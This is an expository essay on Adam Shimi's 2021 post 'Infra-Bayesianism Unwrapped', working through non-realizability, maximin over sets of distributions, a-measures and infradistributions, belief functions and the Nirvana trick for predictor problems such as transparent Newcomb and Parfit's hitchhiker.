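# Adam Shimi's "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped"

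## The 2020 sequence and the problem of a world too complex to model

*Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* is a long post by Adam Shimi, published on 20 January 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It explains infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when it cannot model its world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, set out the theory in a sequence of posts that they began in August 2020. Shimi's post follows "Universality Unwrapped" in his series "AI Alignment Unwrapped".

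The post has three parts. The first covers the problem behind the theory and the earlier research around it, the second surveys the sequence, and the third follows one path through it, towards decision problems in which someone has predicted what the agent will do. Shimi wanted to give readers a good enough map to explore the sequence by themselves. He left out many proofs and results, partly because he was not sure he understood all of them, and he advised anyone who wanted every detail to set aside between two hours and an afternoon.

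In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Kosoy and Appel warn of "the math textbook issue", meaning that readers have to keep in mind many new concepts that build on each other, and cannot get through the sequence in one sitting. They organised a group reading on a chat server. Shimi found the posts "really dense". He thought Kosoy and Appel were good at supplying intuitions, and attributed the difficulty to the complexity of the theory and to links with earlier research that they mentioned quickly or not at all. One reader, commenting under the introduction, called the sequence a favourite among the year's work on the foundations of agency but admitted to not actually understanding it. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start elsewhere.

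### Agents, policies and beliefs

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes actions and receives observations in return, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. A policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible course of events. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A policy's expected utility is the average of the utilities it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so a policy with a 70% chance of utility 1 and a 30% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.7. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent finds out by acting which policy brings the most reward.

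At the start, the agent does not know its environment. It has a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability. The standard way to revise these probabilities is Bayesian updating. The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the latest observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed and then sees three heads in a row, the products are 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 for the fair coin and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the two-headed one. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9.

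Kosoy wants to prove theorems about what such agents will do, and Shimi first asks why anyone should want them. He identifies three assumptions in her research agenda as cruxes, meaning points that decide a disagreement. The first is that experiments alone cannot make advanced AI safe. Failures might happen at a scale where nobody could intervene or even notice, and in some cases a failed experiment would leave no chance to run another, so researchers need an explanation of why a system will behave as intended. Shimi describes this as almost a consensus in the field. The second is that this explanation must come from a mathematical theory. Shimi reports that this is a major source of disagreement, since most researchers would welcome such results but some doubt that they exist. The third is that the best candidate is a theory of reinforcement learning. Shimi considers this fairly well accepted,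 because people who reject the mathematical approach tend to work on deep reinforcement learning anyway. That is weak support, since someone can experiment on such systems without believing that a theory of them would settle whether they are safe.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner can start out badly wrong and still end up right if the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition learning theorists call realizability. Evidence for the true hypothesis then accumulates until the agent trusts it. Without realizability, the usual guarantees no longer apply.

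A later introduction to the theory, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent predicting coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has a fixed bias, with all biases equally likely. After seeing h heads in n flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. If the flips in fact alternate between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half, which is the best that the agent's hypotheses allow. But if the flips come in blocks of doubling length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, the agent's forecasts never settle. After the block of 16 heads, it has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, but the next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of them it gives tails a probability of about two thirds, just as a run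 of 64 heads begins. The same error recurs with each new block, so the agent never arrives at a good forecast, however many flips it sees.

Adding more hypotheses does not fully solve the problem. Shimi points out that the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning rule out a learner that treats all possible hypotheses alike, so some must be excluded. The deeper problem is that a real agent is part of the world it models, and therefore smaller than that world. Diffractor and Kosoy make the same point in terms of computation. The world contains the agent and may contain other, more complex agents, so predicting it exactly takes more computing than the agent can do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy added the case of an agent that improves itself, which has to think about itself but cannot have a perfect model of itself. David Matolcsi, who studied the theory on a research fellowship, gives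 a logical reason for this in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). An agent with such a model could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of whatever the model predicted.

Realizability, the assumption under attack, requires the truth to be one of the hypotheses the agent can compute efficiently, a detail Shimi admits he missed at first. Someone could write down the true hypothesis and still be in the non-realizable case because its predictions are uncomputable or take far too much computation. A complete statement of the laws of physics might be like this, short enough to print but impractical to simulate for a whole planet.

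Learning theory had some results for the non-realizable case. Diffractor and Kosoy mention VC theory, a classical account of how much data a learner needs to pick a nearly best hypothesis from a given class. They found few results for reinforcement learning. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they found was one by Shalizi that assumes ergodicity. Shimi explains this roughly as the assumption that the world's statistics eventually settle into a fixed pattern, which he says will probably happen only around the heat death of the universe.

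Matolcsi gives an example of an agent whose performance guarantee holds inside its hypothesis class but fails outside it. The agent has a good action and a bad one, and all its hypotheses treat each observation as a random draw whose odds depend only on the action just taken. Its policy is to take the bad action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to the good action once the pattern breaks. Under any of the agent's hypotheses, the chance that ten observations in a row fit the pattern is at most 1 in 1,024, so the policy loses very little reward on average and passes the usual tests of a good learner. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it takes the bad action forever. Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived and that nobody has a reason to build this agent, but he points out that the standard theorems do not rule it out.

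### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism addresses this problem by allowing a hypothesis to describe the world only partially. Diffractor and Kosoy suggest that an agent that cannot learn its true environment can still learn some property of it, such as "every other bit is a 0". In this example, the world is an endless string of bits with a 0 at every odd position. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is one probability distribution over all such strings, so it has to assign probabilities to the even bits even if the agent knows nothing about them. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is instead the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to a 0 at each odd position, with no restriction on the rest. The even bits may be coin flips, be all ones, or follow a rule that no computer could calculate. The set is easy to describe even though many of the distributions in it are not.

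Diffractor and Kosoy require the set to be closed (it includes its limit points) and convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member). The set in the example is convex. Suppose one distribution makes the even bits fair coin flips and another makes them all ones. If we mix the two with weights 0.3 and 0.7, each even bit has a 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 chance of being 1. Each odd bit is still certain to be 0, so the mixture belongs to the set.

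Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that gives some prior probability to every computable sequence, also learns bits like these, without using sets as hypotheses. Matolcsi cites a 2011 paper by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that if every second bit has the same fixed value, the method's forecasts for those bits approach certainty, even when the other bits are uncomputable. In 2023, Matolcsi described the question as open for the case where the regular bits only favour one value, with a fixed probability. But no actual machine can run Solomonoff induction, and Matolcsi thinks it should not take a hard theorem to establish that a learning agent notices the pattern in every second bit. With sets as hypotheses, the agent can consider this regularity from the start.

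### From forecasting to acting

Shimi traces the idea back to logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements that nobody has yet had the computing power to settle, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi. It works like a market in which the prices of statements serve as their probabilities. It guarantees that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money by exploiting mistakes in the prices. Shimi explains that this guarantee does not depend on a "true" distribution, so it holds even when the truth is inaccessible.

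Kosoy's earlier paper *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* built on logical induction and on a parallel line of work that includes defensive forecasting. It extended the approach from logic to more general and continuous settings, and it introduced the convex sets. Its guarantees require only that the true distribution lie inside a set that is efficient to compute. If it does, the forecaster learns predictions that have the property the set describes.

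Earlier work had already used sets of probabilities. Shimi names two examples, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* by Walley and *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty* by Peng, and reports that Kosoy and Diffractor heard of them only after finishing most of their research. The front-page summary of the sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, says the theory "builds on" imprecise probability, which is a fair description of how the ideas relate but misleading as history. According to Shimi, the older works also leave out the decision theory that takes up much of the sequence.

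All of this concerns the accuracy of predictions, but a theory of reinforcement learning needs guarantees about expected utility. Under a set of distributions, a policy may have no single expected utility. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing a bit correctly and 0 otherwise, and its only hypothesis is that every bit at an odd position is 0. Guessing 0 at an odd position then has an expected utility of 1 under every distribution in the set, but at an even position its expected utility can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the distribution. Kosoy and Diffractor resolve this by judging a policy by its lowest expected utility across the set.

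Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who takes the human brain as his model of a general intelligence, was not convinced that the change of framework was necessary. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, he agrees that hypotheses should be free to cover some things and leave others alone. Conservation of energy, for example, is a good theory even though it doesn't predict the half-life of tritium. But a prediction market also allows this, since a trader who specialises in Brazilian politics can decline to bet on anything else. Byrnes leans towards the market approach because he thinks it is closer to how the neocortex models the world, and he worries that infra-Bayesianism might require too much computation in practice.

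Kosoy replies in the same post that the market approach covers only passive forecasting, where the agent predicts and thinks, and that it is unclear how to apply the method at all once the agent has to act. She considers infra-Bayesianism more fundamental because it applies to acting agents by definition. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts her third assumption, that the theory should be one of reinforcement learning. She also sees no reason to think infra-Bayesianism is computationally worse than logical induction, and notes that it has workable algorithms in some simple special cases. Those cases do not extend to the brain-scale systems Byrnes was worried about.

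Matolcsi also questions whether incomplete hypotheses can be as incomplete as the example of the bits suggests. A worst-case guarantee only ensures that the agent gets a certain minimum. If the parts of the world it has not modelled turn out better than the worst case, the agent can behave foolishly in the part it has modelled and still stay above that minimum. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket, and this luck is worth more to it than an unburnt hand, it can touch the stove and still meet the guarantee. To prevent this, its hypotheses would also have to account for most of the good things that happen to it. Matolcsi concludes that the agent probably needs a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses, and he is sceptical that anyone will establish which class is detailed enough and still fits inside an agent smaller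 than its world. He nevertheless considers the theory an improvement on classical learning theory.

A commenter under Matolcsi's post replied that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only to test a plausible hypothesis on which doing so pays, but granted that the guarantee itself does not forbid touching it. The commenter also thought it natural to assume that a rich and workable set of hypotheses exists. A version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost qualifies, and fails only if P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The commenter added that deep learning already gets wide-ranging abilities out of simple algorithms, and that there is very likely a mathematical reason for this. The success of deep learning is evidence against the idea that broad competence requires infeasible detail, but it does not supply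 the class of hypotheses that Matolcsi asked for. Matolcsi's reply defended only the stove example.

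## January 2021: how the post builds infradistributions from worst-case reasoning

Shimi begins his account of the theory itself with the rule of judging a policy by its lowest expected utility. An agent whose hypothesis is a set of environments knows which environments are possible but not how likely each one is, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. It therefore cannot average over them. Shimi argues that the only way to get a meaningful guarantee is to assume an adversary, whom the sequence calls Murphy. Murphy looks at the agent's policy and picks the environment in which that policy does worst, so the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case expected utility is highest. This rule is called maximin, which Shimi spells "maxmin".

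Murphy is only a way of picturing a minimum. Diffractor and Kosoy point out that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guaranteed utility. Murphy also picks only the environment, not the random outcomes within it, so if every environment in the set contains a fair coin, Murphy can't control how the coin lands.

Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that any average is a single distribution, which returns the agent to the Bayesian setting, where it has no guarantees if the truth is not in the prior. The agent can then get even the predictable parts of its environment wrong. Suppose bits at odd positions are 1 with probability 0.6 and bits at even positions are 1 with probability 0.8. One hypothesis puts these probabilities at 0.6 and 0.5, and another at 0.5 and 0.7. The second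 fits the even bits so much better that it fits the data better overall, so the agent ends up treating the odd bits as fair coin flips, although the first hypothesis had their probability right.

### Two faults in the obvious way of updating

The agent also has to revise its hypothesis as observations come in. Shimi finds that the obvious method, applying Bayesian updating to each distribution in the set separately, loses information and leads to dynamic inconsistency.

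Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate the loss of information with two distributions, one that gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another that gave it 0.01. Updating each separately rescales both to sum to 1, which erases this fifty-fold difference. They therefore skip the rescaling, so the first keeps a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.01. The results are measures rather than probability distributions, meaning that their weights are non-negative but need not sum to 1.

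On its own, this remedy works badly with worst-case reasoning. Utilities in the theory lie between 0 and 1, so the measure with total weight 0.01 can yield at most 0.01, and the minimum will nearly always fall on it. The agent would then base its decisions on the distribution that predicted worst. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who summarised the theory in a comment under the introduction, explained that a distribution that gave the observation a probability of only 1% gets most of its expected utility from cases where the agent observes something else, and the update discards that utility.

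The same missing utility causes the other fault, dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if the action it takes after an observation differs from the one its best initial plan prescribed. Shimi's main illustration is a stranded hitchhiker whose rescue depends on whether a driver predicts that he will pay later. Shimi also points to an example in the introduction but does not work through it. The repair is easier to follow in that example because nobody in it predicts anything.

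In this example, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 for naming the other. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The four possible policies have these expected utilities:

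| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees 0.5.

If the coin lands heads, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so an agent that updates each environment separately is indifferent between them, even though its plan was clear. Keeping the measures unscaled does not help, because both environments gave heads the same probability. On AXRP, Kosoy attributed the problem to hedging. The best plan may avoid doing too badly in any branch, but an agent that updates naively forgets the other branches and no longer sees the reason for the hedge.

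The fix is to add the utility the agent expected from the branch that did not happen, which Diffractor and Kosoy call the off-history utility. The agent planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails, which contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, with a worst case of 0.5. These are the figures in the table for matching the coin and always saying "tails", and the agent again agrees with its plan.

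The right answer after heads therefore depends on what the agent would have said after tails. If it had committed to the mistake of saying "heads" after tails, its off-history utilities would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case would then be 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so it should now say "heads".

One commenter under the introduction did not see why the earlier self's choice should prevail over the later self's. He changed the example so that saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, but once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" looks better because it earns at least 0.1, while saying "tails" may earn nothing. Kosoy replied that the same complaint applies to Bayesian updating, since priors are subjective and nothing forces a later self to respect an earlier one. She favors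 respecting the earlier self because guarantees about learning are stated relative to the prior, so an algorithm meant to meet them should stay consistent with it. This gives the designer of a learning algorithm a reason to want dynamic consistency, but it leaves open whether someone who has already seen the coin should care.

The table leaves out randomised policies. An agent that said "heads" a quarter of the time after heads, and always said "tails" after tails, would guarantee itself 0.625. The sequence considers only deterministic policies, partly because randomising assumes a source of random bits that the rest of the world can neither read nor influence. An agent with a random number generator can still use it, but the generator counts as part of the environment and may be faulty.

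A measure m together with an off-history utility b of at least 0 is an a-measure, short for "affine measure". Shimi presents this device as the sequence's own, but Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent update rule, which they described as partial orders over policies. She and Appel added the mathematical language of a-measures and functionals. In Shimi's assessment, the device lets an agent make decisions as it goes and still do what it would have committed itself to at the start, but the agent has to work out its off-history utility somehow, and the theory does not specify how.

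### From measures to infradistributions

The sequence defines its objects over sets of outcomes that may be infinite. This requires functional analysis, which extends linear algebra to infinitely many dimensions, and Shimi says he went back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages to follow it. He simplifies this mainly by cutting off histories at some length n, which leaves finitely many outcomes. A measure is then a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and can be treated as a point in finite-dimensional space. An a-measure has one more coordinate, for b.

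The sequence also allows m to be negative in places, provided b is at least as large as the total negative part. Such a pair is an sa-measure. With two outcomes, m = (0.5, −0.2) forms an sa-measure with b = 0.3 but not with b = 0.1. Since no utility exceeds 1, the negative entry can subtract at most 0.2, which a b of 0.3 covers. Shimi mistakenly places sa-measures in a space where every coordinate is non-negative, which contains only a-measures.

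The worst-case expected utility over a set B of sa-measures is

E_B(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in B }, where m(f) = Σ m(x)f(x).

Here f gives the utility of each outcome x, and "inf" (the infimum) is the lowest value in the set or the limit that the values approach from above. An infradistribution is a set B that meets seven conditions.

B must not be empty, and it must be closed and convex, like the sets of distributions that the sequence starts from. Adding limit points or weighted averages to a set does not change E_B(f) for any f, because the infimum already takes limits into account and an average of two members never has a value below the lower of the two. B must also be upper-complete, which means that adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member. This is harmless because no sa-measure has a negative value for utilities between 0 and 1, so adding one cannot lower m(f) +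 b. Shimi's explanation, that the new points have more measure, is not quite right, since with one outcome (−1, 1) is an sa-measure and adding it reduces the measure.

The sequence adds all these harmless points so that each hypothesis has a standard form. Two sets with the same E_B(f) for every f would lead an agent to the same choices, and once both include every point that makes no difference, they are the same set. The sequence needs negative measures because some of the harmless points would be missing without them.

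The fifth condition is that no minimal point of B may contain negative measure. Minimal points are the members of B that cannot be reached by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another member, and they alone determine E_B(f). Shimi finds this condition harder to motivate, and says mainly that a positive measure is a scaled probability distribution and so behaves well. If the pair (−1, 1) were a minimal point, for example, it would give an outcome of utility f a score of 1 − f, and an agent that judged by it would prefer worse outcomes.

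The sixth condition comes in two versions. The stronger, 6a, requires the minimal points to lie in a compact set, which in the finite case means a closed and bounded set. Shimi says he does not know exactly where this matters, and asks readers to accept it as a mathematical simplification. In the sequence, 6a is a convenience that limits the total weight of the measures among the minimal points, which simplifies later proofs and makes it unnecessary to add limit points again after an update. The definition of an infradistribution requires only the weaker version, 6b, under which E_B(f) is uniformly continuous, so a small enough change in the utilities changes the worst case only slightly, whatever the starting utilities. With finitely many outcomes, 6b holds automatically but 6a may fail. For example, with a single outcome of utility f, E_B(f) could be the square root of f, which is so steep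 near 0 that the minimal points include measures of arbitrarily large weight.

The last condition is normalization, which requires the worst case to be 0 if every outcome has utility 0 and 1 if every outcome has utility 1, or E_B(0) = 0 and E_B(1) = 1. An update usually breaks this condition, and the sequence restores it by shifting and rescaling. In the coin example after heads, utility 0 in this branch would give a worst case of 0.25, because of the off-history utility in REVERSE HEADS, and utility 1 would give 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 and dividing by 0.5 turns these into 0 and 1. The scores of the two answers change from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0 and 0.5, so "tails" still scores higher. The procedure fails only if E_B(0) and E_B(1) are equal, which means nothing in the current branch can improve the worst case. Bayesian updating fails in a similar way after an observation of probability 0.

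### The same object as a function

An infradistribution can also be described as a functional instead of a set. The functional h(f) = E_B(f) takes a utility function f and returns a number. One theorem in the sequence lists the properties that h must have if B is an infradistribution, and another recovers B from any h with those properties. Shimi calls this duality crucial for many of the proofs.

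Because h is a minimum of linear expressions, it is concave, or hill-shaped. It is also monotone, so raising the utility of an outcome never lowers h, because the minimal points cannot contain negative measure. Uniform continuity and the values h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 follow directly from the conditions on B, although Shimi cites the continuity condition as "5b" when he means 6b. For any f that takes values outside the range from 0 to 1, h is minus infinity. If a single outcome had utility 1.2, adding (−1, 1) to a member of B would lower its score by 0.2, and upper-completeness allows this any number of times.

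Kosoy finds this view more elegant. She describes a probability distribution as a gadget for taking expected values. In ordinary probability theory the gadget is linear, but an infradistribution only has to be concave, which she compares to risk aversion. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of two outcomes will occur, so h is the smaller of their two utilities. A bet that pays 1 on one outcome and 0 on the other is then worth 0, whichever outcome pays 1. Combining half of each bet guarantees 0.5, so the combination is worth 0.5. If h were linear, the combination would be worth the average of the two bets' values, which is 0.

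Shimi illustrates the case of a single outcome with a picture he credits to Diffractor. A utility function is then one number f between 0 and 1, and each pair (m, b) is a line with slope m and height b at f = 0. The infradistribution consists of all the lines that never fall below h.

Suppose h(f) = min(2f, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 at f = 0.5 and then stays flat. The rising part lies on the line 2f, which is the a-measure (2, 0), and the flat part lies on the constant line 1, which is the a-measure (0, 1). At f = 0.3 these lines have heights 0.6 and 1, so Murphy picks (2, 0). At f = 0.8 the heights are 1.6 and 1, so Murphy picks (0, 1). Both lines are tangents of h, and so are their weighted averages, such as (1, 0.5), which touches h only at the corner. These tangents are the minimal points. The set also contains higher lines, such as (3, 0.2) and the falling line (−1, 2), but they never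 bring the minimum below h. An ordinary probability distribution over one outcome has a single minimal point, (1, 0), and its h is the straight line f.

Upper-completeness is visible here too, though Shimi says too loosely that any line can be added to a line in the set. The added line must be an sa-measure, meaning a line that stays at or above 0 from f = 0 to f = 1.

### Whether the worst case is the right test

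Shah doubted that the theory requires worst-case reasoning. He suspected that best-case reasoning would give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match, and he did not think risk aversion was enough to justify the choice, since risk-averse people do not plan for the literal worst case. Kosoy replied that worst-case reasoning provides a guarantee. If a class of hypotheses is learnable and the true environment satisfies one of them, then an agent that cares enough about the long run gets at least the expected utility guaranteed under that hypothesis. Best-case reasoning gives no comparable guarantee. She also mentioned an unpublished theorem that virtually any guarantee one might want can be written in infra-Bayesian form. Shah accepted the argument about guarantees.

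He still did not see which facts about the world make one infradistribution the right one. He imagined bits produced by another agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1. Someone averse to risk might place a small bet on 1, but someone with complete Knightian uncertainty about the bits would never bet. Kosoy answered that when a hypothesis is a plain set of probability distributions, the best single bet is always everything or nothing. If the probability of a 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.6, an even bet on either 1 or 0 loses on average in the worst case, so the agent doesn't bet. If it lies between 0.55 and 0.6, the agent bets all it can on 1. More general infradistributions can favour betting only part of what the agent has. Kosoy suggested reading them as fuzzy claims about the world, with a guaranteed minimum that varies with the true distribution.

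Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that infra-Bayesian agents are more robust in the worst case than classical ones. This supports Kosoy's point about guarantees, but the paper judges agents by their worst-case performance, which maximin is designed to optimize.

Another commenter objected that in the worst case he would have a stroke within seconds, and that he does not choose his policies by how well they do in that event. Kosoy's answer was that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and applies maximin only inside each one. One hypothesis can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that it holds. In her words, the theory assumes the worst "only of that which is not only unknown but unknowable". If hypothesis B_i has prior probability p_i, the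 agent maximises

Σ p_i E_{B_i}(f),

which is an ordinary average of worst cases.

Shimi leaves this prior out, which makes the theory look more pessimistic than it is. He mentions that the sequence has a version of Bayes' theorem for infradistributions, but he does not explain that it updates the weights of competing hypotheses. His definitions are still correct, because the agent can fold the prior into a single infradistribution by taking one member from each set and averaging them with the prior's weights, for every possible choice of members. But a reader who knows Murphy only from the post would think that the agent has no probabilities over worlds.

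A case that a commenter raised under the introduction shows the difference. An agent is choosing between slot machines, and a meteor might crash through the ceiling at any moment. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that the machines work normally and 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything could happen. If the machines are worth 0.6 and 0.4 under the first hypothesis, and every choice has a worst case of 0 under the second, their scores are 0.57 and 0.38, so the possible meteor doesn't affect the agent's choice.

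The commenter replied that some actions, such as saying tearful goodbyes, keep their value even if the meteor comes. If goodbyes are worth 0.1 with or without the meteor, the agent with this prior still plays the better machine, since 0.57 is more than 0.1. But if the agent has full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, with no prior to limit the danger, the worst case is 0 for playing and 0.1 for goodbyes, so it will spend its time on goodbyes, as the commenter feared.

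## January 2021: how the post explains predictors and the Nirvana trick

The last part of Shimi's post covers problems in which an agent's later choice affects its situation, because someone has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. In the coin example, by contrast, the agent's answer after heads had no effect on how the coin landed. Shimi followed this path through the sequence because it was the most concrete he could find.

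### Two problems with a predictor

Shimi's example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take him to the city if he promises to pay on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying. But the driver is good at reading people, so he can tell if the hitchhiker would refuse, and would then leave him in the desert. The hitchhiker therefore does better by committing to pay.

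*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the post in the sequence that deals with predictors, uses a similar problem called transparent Newcomb. A predictor named Omega sets out two boxes, one of which always contains $1. The other is transparent, and Omega puts $100 in it if it predicts that the agent will take only that box when it sees the box full, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent sees whether the transparent box is full, then takes either that box alone or both. An agent that sees a full box gains an extra dollar by taking both, but an agent that would do so will rarely see a full box.

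Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should act on the policy it would have judged best before observing anything. This judgement includes the effect of the policy on the prediction. If Omega makes a mistake 1% of the time, the four possible policies compare as follows:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Chance of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | 99% | $99.01 |
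| Take one | Take one | 99% | $99.00 |
| Take both | Take both | 1% | $2.00 |
| Take both | Take one | 1% | $1.01 |

UDT recommends the first policy, and it tells the hitchhiker to pay.

Shimi writes that nobody built the concepts of infra-Bayesianism to recover UDT, and that the agreement simply follows from maximin. This is fair for the update rule, which came from requiring dynamic consistency, but wrong for predictors. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* lists handling problems with predictors among the sequence's original aims, and attributes several of its technical choices to the wish to "replicate UDT".

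### Whether the hitchhiker illustrates off-history utility

Shimi introduces the hitchhiker to explain why an agent should keep track of its off-history utility. The story shows why commitment helps, but it doesn't illustrate well how the off-history term works. In an a-measure, that term cannot be negative. A reader who commented under the sequence's first technical post had hoped to represent the harm of being left in the desert as a negative off-history utility, and could not reconcile this with the update rule.

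Diffractor replied with an example in which the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. The hitchhiker's utility is 0 if he dies, 0.4 if he reaches the city and pays, and 0.5 if he reaches it and keeps his money. A policy of paying is therefore worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. When the hitchhiker learns that he is alive, he removes the branch in which he is left in the desert from his measure and adds its utility, which is 0 under both policies, to the off-history term. The policies still differ in value because the branch in which he survives has a weight of 0.99 if his policy is to pay and 0.01 if it is to refuse.

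In the coin example, the off-history utility in each environment depended only on what the agent would have said after tails, so what it said after heads didn't change it. In the hitchhiker problem, the off-history utility does change with the decision in the city, because that decision affects how likely the hitchhiker was to be left in the desert. If death had a utility of 0.2, the off-history utility would be 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for someone who pays and 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 for someone who refuses. No fixed number can represent both cases, so the problem needs a hypothesis that gives different measures for different policies. Shimi later mentions that the hitchhiker is a problem of this kind, but he does not return to the earlier explanation.

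### Belief functions

The sequence calls such a hypothesis a belief function. Its input is a partial policy, which specifies what the agent does up to some point and may leave the rest open. A partial policy that covers a situation must also cover the earlier choices that lead there. The policy's outcome set contains the histories at which its instructions run out and any infinite histories it covers completely. In transparent Newcomb, an agent might have decided to take one box if the box is full but not have decided what to do if it is empty. The outcome set then contains "full, take one, receive $100" and "empty", where the instructions stop.

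For each partial policy, a belief function returns a set of a-measures over the outcome set, where an ordinary environment would return a single probability distribution. Using a set lets the belief function represent Knightian uncertainty, and because the set depends on the policy, it can also represent predictors.

Shimi found it confusing that the sequence never explicitly connects these sets to infradistributions, its main mathematical object. He makes the connection himself, saying that if a belief function meets certain conditions, the sets it returns are infradistributions. This helps connect the two technical posts, but it is slightly too strong. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* normalizes the belief function as a whole, so that the lowest worst case across all policies is 0 and the highest is 1. The set for an individual policy may not be normalized, in which case it is only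 an "inframeasure".

In the hitchhiker example, the method of rescaling changes his choice. After he learns that he is alive, his measure has a total weight of 0.99 if he pays and 0.01 if he refuses. Rescaling each weight to 1 would make paying worth 0.4 and refusing worth 0.5, so he would refuse. Dividing both weights by 0.99 instead makes paying worth 0.4 and refusing worth about 0.005, so he still pays.

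Shimi passes over most of the other conditions. One of them limits how much the distant future can affect the present. If the agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, Omega can make filling the box depend on whether the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not on whether it will do so forever. The proof that a best policy exists depends on this condition.

### Hard-coding the prediction

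People usually picture an environment as responding to the actions an agent takes, not to what the agent would have done in other situations. Shimi presents the Nirvana trick as a way to keep this picture while allowing for predictors.

In transparent Newcomb, the Nirvana trick first replaces the single environment that depends on the agent's policy with four that do not. Each has one of the four policies hard-coded as Omega's prediction, and Omega fills the box based on that prediction, with its usual 1% error rate. If the agent ever acts differently from the hard-coded policy, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives maximal reward. Murphy then chooses among the four environments.

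Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. If Murphy picks the environment with this policy hard-coded, the agent always acts as predicted and expects $99.01. If Murphy picks the one in which the prediction is "always take both", the box is empty 99% of the time and the agent takes both, as predicted. The other 1% of the time, the box is full and the agent takes only one, which contradicts the prediction and sends the agent to Nirvana. In the two remaining environments, the prediction is that the agent takes one box when it is empty, so an empty box would also send the agent to Nirvana.

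If Nirvana gives infinite reward, any chance of reaching it makes the expected reward infinite. Murphy tries to minimize the agent's expected reward and therefore picks the environment with the correct prediction. The same is true for the agent's other three policies, so their worst cases are the payoffs in the table. Maximin then selects the policy that UDT recommends.

The trick relies on worst-case reasoning. In the discussion under the introduction, Diffractor noted that an agent that assumed the best case would instead need a rule that sends it to hell when a prediction is wrong. The infinite reward also requires deterministic policies, because an agent that chose at random would have some chance of contradicting any prediction.

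### Infinite reward or reward 1 forever

Shimi mentions two versions of Nirvana, an immediate infinite reward and a reward of 1 at every later step, and treats them as interchangeable. But his statement that Murphy will never choose an environment where the agent can reach Nirvana is true only of the infinite-reward version.

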